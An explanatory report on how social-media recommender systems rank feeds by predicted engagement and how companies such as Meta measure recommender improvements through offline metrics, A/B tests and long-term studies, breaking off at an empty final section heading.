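# Recommendation systems in media and communications: engagement gains and the risks of faster improvement

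## How a feed is ranked and what counts as engagement

A recommendation system, or recommender, is software that picks items from a large stock and ranks them for a particular user. Online shops use recommenders for products, and streaming services use them for films. On social media, the items are posts and videos, and the ranked list a user scrolls through is the feed. Instagram, Facebook, YouTube, TikTok, X (formerly Twitter) and the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou rely on recommenders. The older alternative is the reverse-chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first without predicting what the user will like.

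Most large platforms order their feeds mainly by predicted engagement, a method called engagement-based ranking. Engagement means recorded behaviour, such as watching, clicking, liking, commenting, sharing and returning. For each post, the recommender estimates how likely the user is to do each of these things, and it places posts with higher estimates nearer the top. Much of the argument about social media is about how well this behaviour reflects what people get out of a feed.

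### From billions of posts to a hundred

Instagram's Explore page, where people go to find something new, is a well-documented example of feed ranking. According to Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023), hundreds of millions of people visit it every day, and the system chooses from billions of items. No company can run a large model over billions of items each time somebody opens an app, so the system narrows the selection in stages. It starts with methods that need little computation and saves the more demanding ones for the few items that remain.

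The first step, retrieval, collects candidates from several sources that run in parallel, each contributing some hundreds of items. One source may take trending posts, while another looks for items similar to those the user has liked, saved or shared. A third uses a pair of neural networks called "two towers". One network turns facts about the user into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a position on a map, and the other does the same for the item. Training adjusts these positions so that users are close to the items they engaged with. When someone opens Explore, the system computes that person's position and fetches the items nearby.

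Neither network uses the other's input, so Instagram can compute the item positions ahead of time, which makes the method fast. However, the model cannot use facts that involve both the user and the item, such as the user's history with the post's author. Meta describes such facts as usually the most powerful. The networks learn from events such as likes, so engagement is already the target at this stage.

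According to *Instagram Explore AI system*, which Meta updated in June 2026, retrieval now yields up to 1,500 items. A light network cuts these to 100, and a heavier one ranks those 100. In the 2023 version, Meta trained the light network to predict which items the heavier one would rank near the top.

For each of the remaining items, the heavy network estimates many probabilities at once. On Explore, these include the chance that the user will follow the author, look at the post for more than five seconds, watch more than 95% of a video, comment, save, reshare, or click "Not Interested". Each prediction uses its own set of signals. The set for the 95% prediction includes how many other people watched that far and how much time this user has spent on the author's posts.

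Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system* gives a similar list for short videos on Facebook. The system predicts how long someone will watch a reel partly from how often others finished it and which reels the user recently liked, watched or shared. It also predicts how likely the user is to keep watching reels after opening one in full screen, and how likely they are to move on to the next. A reel's ranking can therefore depend partly on what the user is likely to do after it ends.

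These systems also predict things other than behaviour. For recommendations in the main feed, Instagram estimates how informative a post is, based only on a large language model's reading of the post, according to Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*. The Facebook feed has over 100 prediction models, according to Meta's *Ranking and content*, and one predicts whether the user would call a post "worth your time" in a survey. Still, most predictions on the published lists are about behaviour, such as clicks, comments, shares and viewing time.

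### The weighted score

To put posts in order, the system has to turn all these probabilities into one number. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. In Meta's 2023 description of Explore, the formula looks like this:

Score = W(click) × P(click) + W(like) × P(like) − W(see less) × P(see less) + …

P is the predicted probability that this user will take the action, and W is the weight the company gives that action. The minus sign applies to a request to see less of such content.

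A simple example has two posts and only two user actions. Post A is pleasant, and many people will like it without having much to say. Post B starts arguments.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score with both weights at 1 | Score with comments weighted 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Post B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

With equal weights A wins. When a comment counts fifteen times as much as a like, A scores 0.10 + 15 × 0.02 = 0.40 and B scores 0.05 + 15 × 0.05 = 0.80, so B goes first by a wide margin. The order flips as soon as the comment weight passes about 1.7. Nothing about the posts or the user has changed, and the predictions are exactly as accurate as before. Somebody at the company changed a number. (Facebook made a change of this kind in 2018, with real weights in the same range.)

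Now suppose B also has a 0.01 chance of a "see less" click, A has none, and the weight on that action is 50. B's score drops by 0.50 to 0.30, which puts A back on top. Rare actions need large weights to affect the ranking, which is why published weights can look lopsided.

Published weights exist for one platform, X. The documentation released with the code of its For You feed in May 2026 describes the same procedure of retrieval, predictions for actions such as replying, reposting, blocking and reporting, and then a weighted sum with negative weights for the hostile actions. X's engineers had also removed every hand-made input about content relevance, so one large model infers relevance from what the user liked, replied to and shared. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reported that the working weights, released on 13 August 2026, counted copying a post's link 40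 times as much as a like.

JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights multiply one viewer's predicted probabilities, and that the formula doesn't count the likes or reports a post has received. A like had a weight of 0.5 and a report a weight of −234. If a viewer has a one in ten thousand chance of reporting a post, the post loses 0.0234 points for that viewer, about what it would gain from a 5% chance of a like. People who claimed that one report cancels 468 likes were wrongly applying the weights to counts.

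Any statement about what a platform rewards needs a date, because the weights also change. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted after an earlier code release that platforms adjust them often. Mick, a user who reads each release, reported in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by December 2026 X had raised the weight of a like to 0.708 and the penalty for a predicted "not interested" from 43.2 in August to 55.72.

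### Last adjustments, and what the system learns from

After scoring posts, platforms adjust the results before showing them. Instagram filters out or lowers the rank of items that other models flag as potentially harmful, and it can apply rules such as never showing two posts by the same author in a row. X's August code lowered the score of each additional post by the same author, with the second keeping 62.5% of its score. Facebook mixes recommended posts with those from friends and followed pages, then adds advertisements.

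As the user scrolls, the platform logs what happens, and those logs become the training data for the next version of the models. Meta wrote in its 2023 account that it could retrain the Explore models every hour to keep up with changing trends. The logs can contain reactions only to posts that the recommender showed, and creators who see which posts do well may make more of the same. When a recommender's output shapes the data or content it is later trained on, the process is called a feedback loop.

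### What engagement leaves out

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest public account of how platforms use these measures. It reports on a one-day workshop with people from seven large platforms. The paper defines engagement as an action that a user takes on an item. Retention is a measure of the user, based on whether the person chooses to come back, and can be counted in daily active users, for example. In everyday talk, "engagement" often covers both.

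Satisfaction is what people say about a post or an app when asked, and it can differ from what their behaviour suggests. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content as it approaches the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports a related gap, found by asking randomly chosen viewers how well a video matched their interests. Meta's earlier rules for inferring interests had a precision of 48.3%, meaning that when the rules marked a video as a match, the viewer agreed less than half the time.

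Meta then trained a model to predict the survey answers and added the prediction to the ranking score. In a live test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Ratings and engagement can therefore improve together, at least when the existing ranking leaves room for both. But the survey question was narrow, since someone can find every video a good match and still regret the time spent watching.

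Wellbeing is further away still, and much harder to move in an experiment. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a ranking change typically shifts broad measures such as wellbeing or polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. When Instagram tried hiding like counts, users reported 2% less negative social comparison, but general wellbeing did not measurably change. The workshop's participants warned against reading such results as proof that platforms do no harm, since an experiment on individual users misses effects on publishers and on society, and a small average can hide a large effect on a few people. The results do show that a routine test usually can't determine whether a ranking change affects wellbeing.

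Finally, revenue is distinct from engagement, though the two are fairly directly linked. These apps are free for most users and earn most of their money from advertisers. Ads appear between posts, so time spent scrolling is a rough proxy for how much ad space the platform can sell. Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025), a post by Instagram's infrastructure engineers, says it might be worthwhile to double costs for a change that increased time spent by 1%, though probably not for an increase of 0.05%.

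A platform's revenue is only loosely tied to how long users stay, because more effective ads can raise revenue without longer visits. Meta (2026) credits a new ad-ranking model, launched on Instagram in late 2025, with 3% more ad conversions (purchases and other actions that advertisers want) and a 5% higher click-through rate among the users it targeted.

### From followed accounts to watch time

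Feeds on the early social networks showed posts from friends and followed accounts, often newest first. Platforms first changed the order. Instagram and Twitter began ranking posts by predicted engagement in 2016, and Reddit did so in 2021. They had good commercial reasons. Twitter kept one group of users on the chronological feed after its switch, and a 2022 analysis found that they saw about 38% fewer posts a day than users with the ranked feed. Several companies at the workshop described similar long-running comparisons, in which users on chronological feeds spent less time on the platform for months or years. The ranked feeds in those comparisons also used quality filters and other ranking terms, so the whole difference can't be attributed to predicted engagement.

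Feeds then began to draw on more than the accounts a user follows. TikTok and its imitators mostly show videos from strangers, and the older networks moved in the same direction. During that shift, Social Media Today reported Meta's figures for the share of posts recommended by its AI, which were more than 20% on Facebook and about 40% on Instagram. Even a very good recommender can do little with a short list of followed accounts, so better predictions make more difference when it can also choose from everyone else's posts.

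Over the same years, what the systems predicted also changed. YouTube used to rank videos for clicks, which a misleading title can attract as easily as a good video. In 2012 it switched to a combination of clicks and watch time. Clicks dropped at first, but over time more people kept coming back.

### Tests and targets

YouTube's clicks were a proxy metric, a quantity that is easy to measure and a company optimises in place of its real goal. Watch time is also a proxy, and probably a better one. Companies rely on proxies because they can't measure the real goal, such as user satisfaction or profit over a decade, from two weeks of logs.

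Companies decide whether a change helps by running an A/B test. They give the changed system to one random group of users, leave a second random group on the old one, and compare the two. Because users are assigned at random, a difference larger than chance would produce is due to the change. At the platforms in the workshop, these tests typically run for one or two weeks. If the result is good, the company launches the change to everyone.

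Companies give special roles to some of the dozens of metrics a test produces. The north-star metric is the main measure by which a company judges a change after live testing. For the survey model on Facebook Reels, Meta pointed to what it calls a "tier 0" measure of user retention. A guardrail metric is one that a change must not worsen beyond a set limit. When Instagram's engineers tune the weights of the Explore score, they can choose one metric to maximise and limit how far certain others may fall. An automatic search then tries out weights on live users, which can take more than a month. A quicker method uses offline metrics, which engineers compute from stored data without showing users anything. It takes hours to set up, but it only works where the offline metrics reliably track the live ones.

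The claim that a platform "maximises engagement" can refer to goals or measures at several levels. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the goals of the whole company, a team's goals over six to twelve months, the metrics used to decide whether to launch a change, and the terms in the ranking score. A company may sincerely aim for long-term retention overall and still approve each change based on two weeks of clicks and viewing time.

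By May 2025, Instagram was running more than 1,000 models, and better launch tools had taken it from a few launches a week to more than ten. The company approved each launch based on something it could measure. If those measures miss part of what matters to users, it is unclear how improving the measures faster will affect them.

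## How recommender quality is measured, and a Facebook test whose early result misled

Companies judge a change to a recommender by scoring it offline on stored data, testing it on live users, or asking users what they think. Offline scoring takes the fewest resources, so it usually comes first, and only changes that do well go on to an A/B test with live users. Kuaishou's AgentX, a 2026 system in which AI agents propose and code the changes, also screens its ideas through a series of tests. All of these methods can give a clear but wrong answer.

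### Scores on stored data

To compute an offline metric, engineers take logs of what users did and hide the latest part, such as each person's last day, from the new model. The model ranks items for each user, and the engineers check how high it placed the items that the user watched or clicked in the hidden part. Those items count as relevant, and all others count as irrelevant.

A common measure of recommender quality is NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain). In its simplest form, each relevant item earns 1/log₂(rank + 1) points, so an item earns more near the top of the list than further down. Engineers add up the points and divide by the highest total that any order could reach, which gives a score between 0 and 1. If only one item is relevant, the highest total is 1, so a model that ranks the item first scores 1/log₂(2) = 1 and a model that ranks it third scores 1/log₂(4) = 0.5.

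AUC, the "area under the curve", is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen relevant item above a randomly chosen irrelevant one. Scoring items at random gives 0.5 on average. If the only relevant item in a list of ten is at rank 3, it ranks above seven of the nine others, so the AUC is 0.78.

| Rank of the one relevant item | NDCG | AUC, list of 10 | AUC, list of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
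| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.999 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.998 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.991 |

In a long list, AUC barely changes if the relevant item moves from first to tenth, a difference that matters a good deal to someone looking at a phone screen. AUC is better suited to checking one prediction at a time, such as the chance of a like, but even then it depends only on the order of the predictions. If a model doubled all its like probabilities, the AUC for likes would stay the same, but likes would count twice as much in the weighted score that orders the feed.

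A deeper problem is that the stored data contain no reactions to posts the old system didn't show. Suppose that system ranked a cooking video first and the user watched it. A new model ranks a documentary first, which this user would have liked more, and the cooking video second. The user never saw the documentary, so it counts as irrelevant and the NDCG falls from 1 to 0.63. As *Advances and Challenges in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2021) points out, a user who hasn't consumed an item doesn't necessarily dislike it. Testing on stored data therefore favours models that resemble the old system.

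This is one source of the offline-online gap, the difference between how a change scores on stored data and what it does when real users get it. Stored data also can't show how people would react to a feed that nobody has seen yet. For example, ten videos on the same subject may each suit a user but be dull when watched together. A better offline score is therefore a reason to run a live test, but only weak evidence of how the test will turn out.

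### What offline research has had to correct

University researchers rarely have a platform to experiment on, so much of the published work on recommenders depends on offline metrics. A new method has to beat a baseline, meaning an existing method run on the same data. Researchers who tune their own model for weeks but leave the baseline at its default settings can report progress where there is none. *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (Said and Bellogín, 2026) cites several earlier studies which found that weak baselines, poor tuning and inconsistent test procedures had misled the field.

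The main conference on recommenders responded in 2020 with a track for papers that check or support earlier work. The track grew from two papers that year to 22 in 2025. Said and Bellogín reviewed all 51 and found better documentation and more shared code, but also the same few datasets, algorithms and metrics as elsewhere in the field. A result reproduced on film ratings may still be of little use to an engineer working on a video feed. Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025) are harsher in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, arguing that researchers have kept adding sophisticated models to foundations that a critic called broken in 2011.

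Sampled metrics were another flawed shortcut. Ranking every item for every user takes a lot of computing, so many researchers ranked the relevant item against only a small sample. The original tests of BERT4Rec, a well-known model that predicts the next item in a user's history, used 100 sampled items for each relevant one, according to *A Systematic Review and Replicability Study of BERT4Rec for Sequential Recommendation* (2022).

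An invented example shows how testing against a sample of items can favour the worse model. Two models rank a catalogue of 10,000 items and are scored by how often the relevant item reaches the top ten. Model A always ranks it 100th, so it scores 0%. Model B ranks it first for half the users and 5,000th for the rest, so it scores 50%. If the relevant item is instead ranked against only 100 other items drawn at random, on average about one of them will outrank it under Model A. A then scores close to 100%, while B stays at about 50%.

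Krichene and Rendle proved that such reversals can happen with NDCG and several other common metrics. *Revisiting Alternative Experimental Settings for Evaluating Top-N Item Recommendation Algorithms* (2020) found that sampling did change the order of real algorithms, though less so with larger samples. There is no good reason to sample a small dataset, but real catalogues can contain tens of millions of items. *On the Theoretical Foundation of Model Comparison and Evaluation for Recommender System* (2024), a dissertation, therefore develops ways to estimate the full metric from a sample.

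### Noise in live tests

An A/B test avoids the problem of missing reactions, since users respond to what the new system shows them. But people vary widely in how much they use an app, so two random groups will differ a little even if both get the same feed. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the new system had no effect. By convention, a result with a p-value below 0.05 is called "statistically significant".

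Power is the chance that a test will detect an effect of a given size if it exists. For the usual 80%, Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, give a rule of thumb:

n = 16σ²/δ²

Here n is the number of users in each group, σ² is the variance of the metric, and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. If 3.7% of visitors normally buy something, detecting a relative change of 10% takes about 41,600 users per group. Because δ is squared, detecting a 1% change takes a hundred times as many users, or more than four million per group. Changes at a mature platform are often smaller than 1%.

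Engineers can get more out of the same users with CUPED, a method that uses data from before the experiment. Somebody who watched an hour of video a day last month will probably watch about an hour this month, whichever group they are in. CUPED subtracts the part of each person's result that their past behaviour predicts:

Adjusted result = Y − θ(X − average X)

Y is the person's viewing during the test, X is their viewing before it, and θ is the slope of the line that best predicts Y from X. The adjustment multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the two periods. With a correlation of 0.7, about half the variance remains, so the test needs about half as many users for the same precision. The change can't have affected X, which was measured before it, so the adjustment leaves the estimated effect unbiased. It doesn't help with new users, who have no viewing history.

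A larger sample doesn't reduce interference, which occurs when one user's version of the system affects another user's behaviour. Suppose a new ranking makes people comment more. Some of those comments go to friends who still have the old ranking, and those friends come back to read them. Usage then rises in both groups, so the test understates the effect. Companies can reduce interference by assigning whole clusters of connected users to the same version, but then they have fewer independent units to compare. A small test can also miss how creators would adapt to the new system, because they have little reason to change what they make while only 1% of their audience has it.

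Users may also react to a change because it is new. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most of them thought these novelty effects were common, but they disagreed about how often the effects change a decision. One platform discards the first few days of data. When Pinterest added badges (small markers that alert users to something new), daily use rose by 7%, but the effect later shrank to 2.5%. Effects can also grow over time. The participants said that a ranking change on social media takes around a month to show half of its long-term effect on daily active users.

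### How many wins are real

A threshold of 5% doesn't mean that 5% of the winning changes are false. That share depends on how many of the ideas were any good to begin with. If p is the proportion of tested changes that truly help, and α is the chance that a useless change passes, then:

False share of wins = α(1 − p) / (α(1 − p) + power × p)

If a company tests 1,000 changes, of which 10% are good, and each test has 80% power, about 80 of the 100 good changes will pass. With a two-sided 5% threshold, each useless change has a 2.5% chance of looking like an improvement, so about 22 or 23 of the 900 useless changes will also pass. About 22% of the roughly 102 changes that pass will therefore be useless.

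Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer applied the formula to success rates that companies or their former staff had published. Low power makes things much worse.

| Source of the success rate | Changes that help | False share of wins at 80% power | At 20% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% | 20.0% |
| Bing | 15% | 15.0% | 41.5% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22.0% | 52.9% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 26.4% | 59.0% |

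These figures are rough because no company knows its true success rate, but an independent estimate is in the same range. *False Discovery in A/B Testing* examined 2,766 experiments on a commercial testing platform and estimated that 18% to 25% of results significant at the 5% level were false positives, mainly because about 70% of the effects tested were truly zero.

By the same formula, if a company speeds up its testing and tries many more ideas, but only 5% of them are good, the share of apparent wins that are false rises to 37% at the same threshold and power. Looking at dozens of metrics adds to the problem. When a change does nothing, an average of two out of 40 unrelated metrics will still be significant at the 5% level. Well-known remedies are to use a stricter threshold or to run a second test of anything that looks like a win.

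Even real gains look larger than they are, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. Suppose a change truly adds 0.10% to time spent, and the test's standard error, the typical size of its random error, is also 0.10%. The measured gain has to exceed about 0.196% to be statistically significant. The change will pass roughly one time in six, and whenever it does, the measured gain will be at least about twice the true gain.

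In an extreme case from web design, a 2023 study reported that rounding the corners of buttons raised clicks by 55%, based on 919 visits. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues repeated the test on three websites with roughly two to three million users each (*Power Analysis is Essential*, 2025). The estimated gains were 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, and none was statistically significant.

Large platforms have far more data, but they are also looking for far smaller effects. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), all at Meta, used 167 experiments that the company had run a second time on new samples. Their method moves each estimate towards zero, by a lot when the test was noisy and the estimate unremarkable, and by very little when the effect was huge. The adjusted estimates were on average 21% closer than the original ones to the results of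 the second tests. Adding up the unadjusted gains from a year of launches will therefore usually exaggerate their combined effect, even if every launch was a good decision.

### Asking users

Platforms use surveys to learn whether a post was worth a user's time, which clicks alone don't show. They put the question below the post for a small random sample of users and posts. No user answers enough of these questions for a platform to rank a whole feed from the answers alone, so engineers train a model on them to predict the rest, as Meta did for Facebook Reels. Such models use data on the post, the user and the user's past engagement. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe already used surveys about individual posts.

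Random sampling is an advantage because a small minority of users produces most of the likes and comments. But the sample is incomplete because people can ignore the question, and those who answer may differ from those who don't.

Survey answers are also hard to use. On a five-point scale, most people choose 4 or 5, partly because "worth your time" is an easy standard to meet. YouTube tried to spread the answers out with options that ran from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Answers also depend on wording, so asking whether a post makes you angry gets different results from asking whether it would make people angry. One platform said its models' predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, which means they account for about 4% of the variation. Averaged over millions of posts, such predictions can still improve a feed, but they are a poor guide to what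 one person thinks of one video.

There is some evidence that using surveys helps. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models was associated with better long-term retention, although Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this. The company also chooses the survey question, and former employees have said that Facebook picked "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. That may be sensible, but it makes the survey a less independent check on the company's judgement. A 2023 audit of Twitter directly measured how much such answers differ from what people click on.

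### Fewer notifications on Facebook

A notification is a recommendation that arrives when the app is closed. For each one, Facebook predicts how likely the user is to want it and to open the app after receiving it, according to Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system*. The signals include how many notifications of that type the user has clicked before. Sending another notification takes almost no resources and will bring some people back within minutes, so a short test will tend to favour sending more.

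For more than a year, Facebook sent one group of users only the relevant notifications and a control group the usual number. Sigerson and colleagues report that the group with fewer notifications spent less time on Facebook at first, but more than the control group after a year. If Facebook had stopped the test during the initial decline, it would have rejected a change that eventually increased use. Meta published the result in 2022 as *Notifications: Why less is more*, and said that sending only a few notifications had also raised satisfaction.

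A likely explanation is that people learn how interesting notifications tend to be. In an invented example, someone gets ten notifications a day and opens 5% of them, or one every two days. If the system sends only the best two and the person opens 15% of those, visits fall by 40%. If the person then notices that the remaining notifications are usually interesting and starts to open 30%, visits rise to 20% above the old level. The early measurement would be correct for people whose habits still came from the old system. Other explanations are possible, and Sigerson and colleagues stress that the causes of such shifts are varied and need more study.

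Instagram reached a similar policy by a different method. Notifications chosen by predicted clicks often go to people who were about to open the app anyway, so the team built a model that estimates how much difference the notification itself makes. Meta (2022) reported that Instagram could then send substantially fewer notifications without any decline in engagement.

### How often the early result misleads

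Most short tests correctly show the direction of the long-term effect. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 Netflix tests in which the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Microsoft's researchers once looked for a significant result that later became significant in the opposite direction, but found none. The workshop's participants thought reversals get more attention in the literature than they deserve, because they make better stories.

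However, the known exceptions include changes to content quality. Facebook kept a group of users on feeds with fewer of the ranking terms that push down clickbait and pages stuffed with ads. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts and were more active by most measures. After two years, they were less active than other users. YouTube saw the opposite pattern when it ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above the comparison group's.

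The reassuring evidence from Netflix covers only two months, so it can't rule out an effect that takes two years to appear. Few companies run enough long tests to learn how often such delayed effects occur. Teams also usually stop a test early when the result is very good or very bad, so the tests that run long are not a representative sample.

A short-term measure can also stop predicting long-term results once a team tries to raise it. One participant gave the example of a platform where use after seven days had always predicted use after 60 days. A team could raise the seven-day figure by sending everyone a notification every seven days, but that figure would then no longer predict use after 60 days. The more ideas a company tests against the same short-term measure, the more likely it is to find one that raises the measure without improving the long-term result.

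### Google's study of ads

Google had a similar problem with ads on its search page. Showing more ads brings in more money at first, but people who keep clicking on poor ones may stop looking at ads altogether. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* how they separated this learned habit of ignoring ads, called ad blindness, from the immediate effect of showing more ads.

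They gave one group the changed ads for about three months, then showed this group and the control group exactly the same ads. Any difference in clicking then had to come from what the users had learned during the previous months. This design gives no result until the end, so the researchers added a second comparison. Each day they drew a fresh set of users and gave them the changed ads for that day only. The fresh group and the long-term group saw the same kind of ads that day, so the gap in clicking between them showed how far habits had shifted.

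Across ten changes to the ads system, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. It depended on ad quality, which Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, measured by the ads' relevance and by the pages they linked to. The effect was especially strong on phones. Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search page by about 50% over two years and reported that this benefited both users and the business.

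The Google study is stronger evidence about the cause than the Facebook test, because its design isolates learned behaviour, whereas a comparison of time spent combines the effects of everything that happened in a year. In both cases, an easy way to get a response today made users less willing to respond later, and restraint turned out to serve the company's long-term interest.

Even long-term use does not measure how much people benefit. *Experiment Registration for The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, 2025) describes a Facebook experiment in which a random group of users saw no ads in their feeds for years. Researchers measured how much people valued Facebook by paying them to give it up. Among 53,083 users, those with ads and those without valued it about equally. Either the ads bothered people little, or they brought benefits, such as useful products, that made up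 for the annoyance. A company can therefore learn a lot about how ads change clicking over the years and still know little about whether users are better off.

### Harms outside the usual metrics

Long tests detect harms that eventually drive people away, but are much less likely to detect harms that keep people watching. Two people who each watch an hour of videos every night look the same in watch time, daily use and retention, even if one enjoys it and the other wants to stop after ten minutes but can't. The logs record the hour, but not the sleep or homework it replaced. A change that makes compulsive use more common may therefore raise every standard measure of success, whether the test lasts two weeks or two years.

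A feed full of diet videos can be dangerous for a person with an eating disorder, but the average over all users will barely change because the videos are harmless for most viewers. Sigerson and colleagues add that short tests include too many heavy users and may miss people who didn't open the app during the test, including those put off by an earlier change. The tests also leave out parents, teachers and others affected by someone else's feed.

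Narrower questions can detect some of this. Meta has regularly surveyed users about whether they came across bullying, nudity, misinformation and other problems in the previous seven days. In 2020, Instagram used such questions to compare users who had its recent changes with a group that didn't. It found that the changes had reduced the severity of the bullying people reported but hadn't made it less common. One platform told the earlier workshop that it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers. Researchers have also described a change to YouTube's recommender that aimed to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users who saw the most of it, rather than for the average user. A company running such a test first has to decide which content is unhealthy and who is seeing too much of it.

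## Instagram and Facebook from 2023 to 2026: how much time better recommendations add

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and the text-based app Threads, publishes few of its A/B tests. Most of what the public knows about the effect of its recommenders comes from its quarterly earnings calls. Executives usually mention a gain from better recommendations, but what they measure and what they compare it with change from quarter to quarter.

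### The reported gains in order

In April 2023, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that AI recommendations had raised time spent on Instagram by more than 24% since the launch of Reels, the app's short videos. Instagram introduced Reels widely in 2020, so the figure covers nearly three years in which the app gained many new videos and also improved its ranking. It is hard to say how much either change alone would have increased time spent.

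Later figures covered shorter periods. In October 2024, Zuckerberg credited better recommendations with 8% more time on Facebook and 6% more on Instagram since the start of that year. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), he reported gains of 5% on Facebook and 6% on Instagram "just this quarter". In the *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), he reported another 5% for Facebook and 10% for Threads. For the last quarter of 2025, Meta reported views on Facebook instead of time spent. Meta's *2026* (2026), a post about the company's plans, credits ranking changes with 7% more views of posts and videos other than ads.

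Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said in the company's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that time spent on Instagram had grown by at least 10% in a year, largely because of better recommendations. She also said that one new ranking system for Reels had increased visits to the Instagram app by 0.15%.

*Meta offers insights on individual platform growth* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes Li as saying that launches in the third quarter of 2026 had raised time spent on Reels by over 4%. Time per Instagram user also reached a record.

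| Period | Reported change | Compared with | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to early 2023 | Over 24% more time on Instagram | Before Reels | Attribution |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 5% more time on Facebook, 6% on Instagram | No stated baseline | Attribution |
| Third quarter of 2025 | Over 30% more video time on Instagram | A year earlier | Yearly growth |
| Second quarter of 2026 | At least 10% more time on Instagram | A year earlier | Yearly growth |
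| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.15% more sessions on Instagram | The older ranking system | Experimental lift |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Over 4% more time on Reels | Without the quarter's launches | Attribution |

### Growth, attribution and lift

Yearly growth measures how much an app's use has changed over twelve months, whatever the cause. Instagram's 2026 figure is growth in the total time spent by all users, so it includes time spent by new users. It also includes the effects of new features and outside events, such as the football World Cup that began that June.

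An attribution is the company's estimate of how much its own work contributed to growth, and it can differ widely from the growth itself. Suppose better ranking adds 6% to the time people spend on an app, but a rival draws away 4%. Time then grows by only 1.8%, since 1.06 × 0.96 = 1.018. If better ranking on another app adds just 2% but the number of users rises by 8%, total time grows by about 10%, even though the recommender improved less.

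A sound way to estimate a quarter's total gain is to keep a small random group of users on the old system throughout and compare them with everyone else at the end. Adding up the gains from separate tests is easier but tends to overstate the total, partly because of the winner's curse and partly because the gains from two changes may overlap. Zuckerberg and Li didn't say which method produced their figures.

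An experimental lift is the difference between two randomly assigned groups in an A/B test. Li didn't call the 0.15% an experimental lift, but it almost certainly is one. Instagram use surely varies by more than 0.15% from week to week, so comparing use before and after the launch couldn't have detected a change that small.

Facebook's figures show why these gains can't simply be compounded. Meta credited recommendations with 5% more time on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025, and it reported the 7% rise in views for the following quarter. Yet Meta reported only 9% more video time on Facebook worldwide in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The measures differ, so the figures don't contradict each other. But either some of the gains faded or overlapped, or time on Facebook would have fallen without them. In the second case, the recommender may have mattered more than the 9%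 growth suggests.

### How much 0.15% is

Instagram has 2 billion daily users, according to Meta. If each opened the app eight times a day, an invented but plausible number, there would be 16 billion sessions a day, and a 0.15% increase would add 24 million. Each person would make one extra visit about every 83 days, too small a change to notice.

If people spend half an hour a day on Instagram and that time also rises by 0.15%, each person spends 2.7 more seconds a day on the app. Together, that adds 1.5 million hours a day.

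Only a very large platform can detect an effect of this size. The rule of thumb for sample sizes gives 16/0.0015², or about 7.1 million users in each group, if the standard deviation of sessions per user is as large as the average. Many apps have fewer users than that in total, though it is less than 0.4% of Instagram's daily users.

In October 2025, Meta said Reels was bringing in revenue at a rate of over $50 billion a year. If revenue rose in proportion to viewing, each 0.15% increase in viewing would be worth about $75 million a year. The true figure is probably lower, because advertisers don't raise their budgets just because people watch for longer, but it could still pay for many engineers.

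Meta called this its largest improvement to Reels ranking from a single release, so the usual release must add much less. If a company achieved a lasting 0.15% increase in sessions every week, it would have 8.1% more sessions after a year. Sessions are also harder to increase than the length of a visit, because people who have closed the app must decide to open it again, while a better next video can keep them watching. Li said the release had done particularly well on time spent, but she gave no figure.

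The 4% from the third quarter of 2026 is a much larger effect, but it applies only to Reels. *Instagram shares Reels creation tips in new guide* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Reels take up more than half of users' time on Instagram. If the share is half and a person spends 30 minutes a day on the app, 4% more Reels time adds 36 seconds a day. Total time on Instagram rises by 2% if all 36 seconds are new, by 1% if half of them replace time elsewhere in the app, such as looking at photos, and not at all if all of them do.

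### Longer histories

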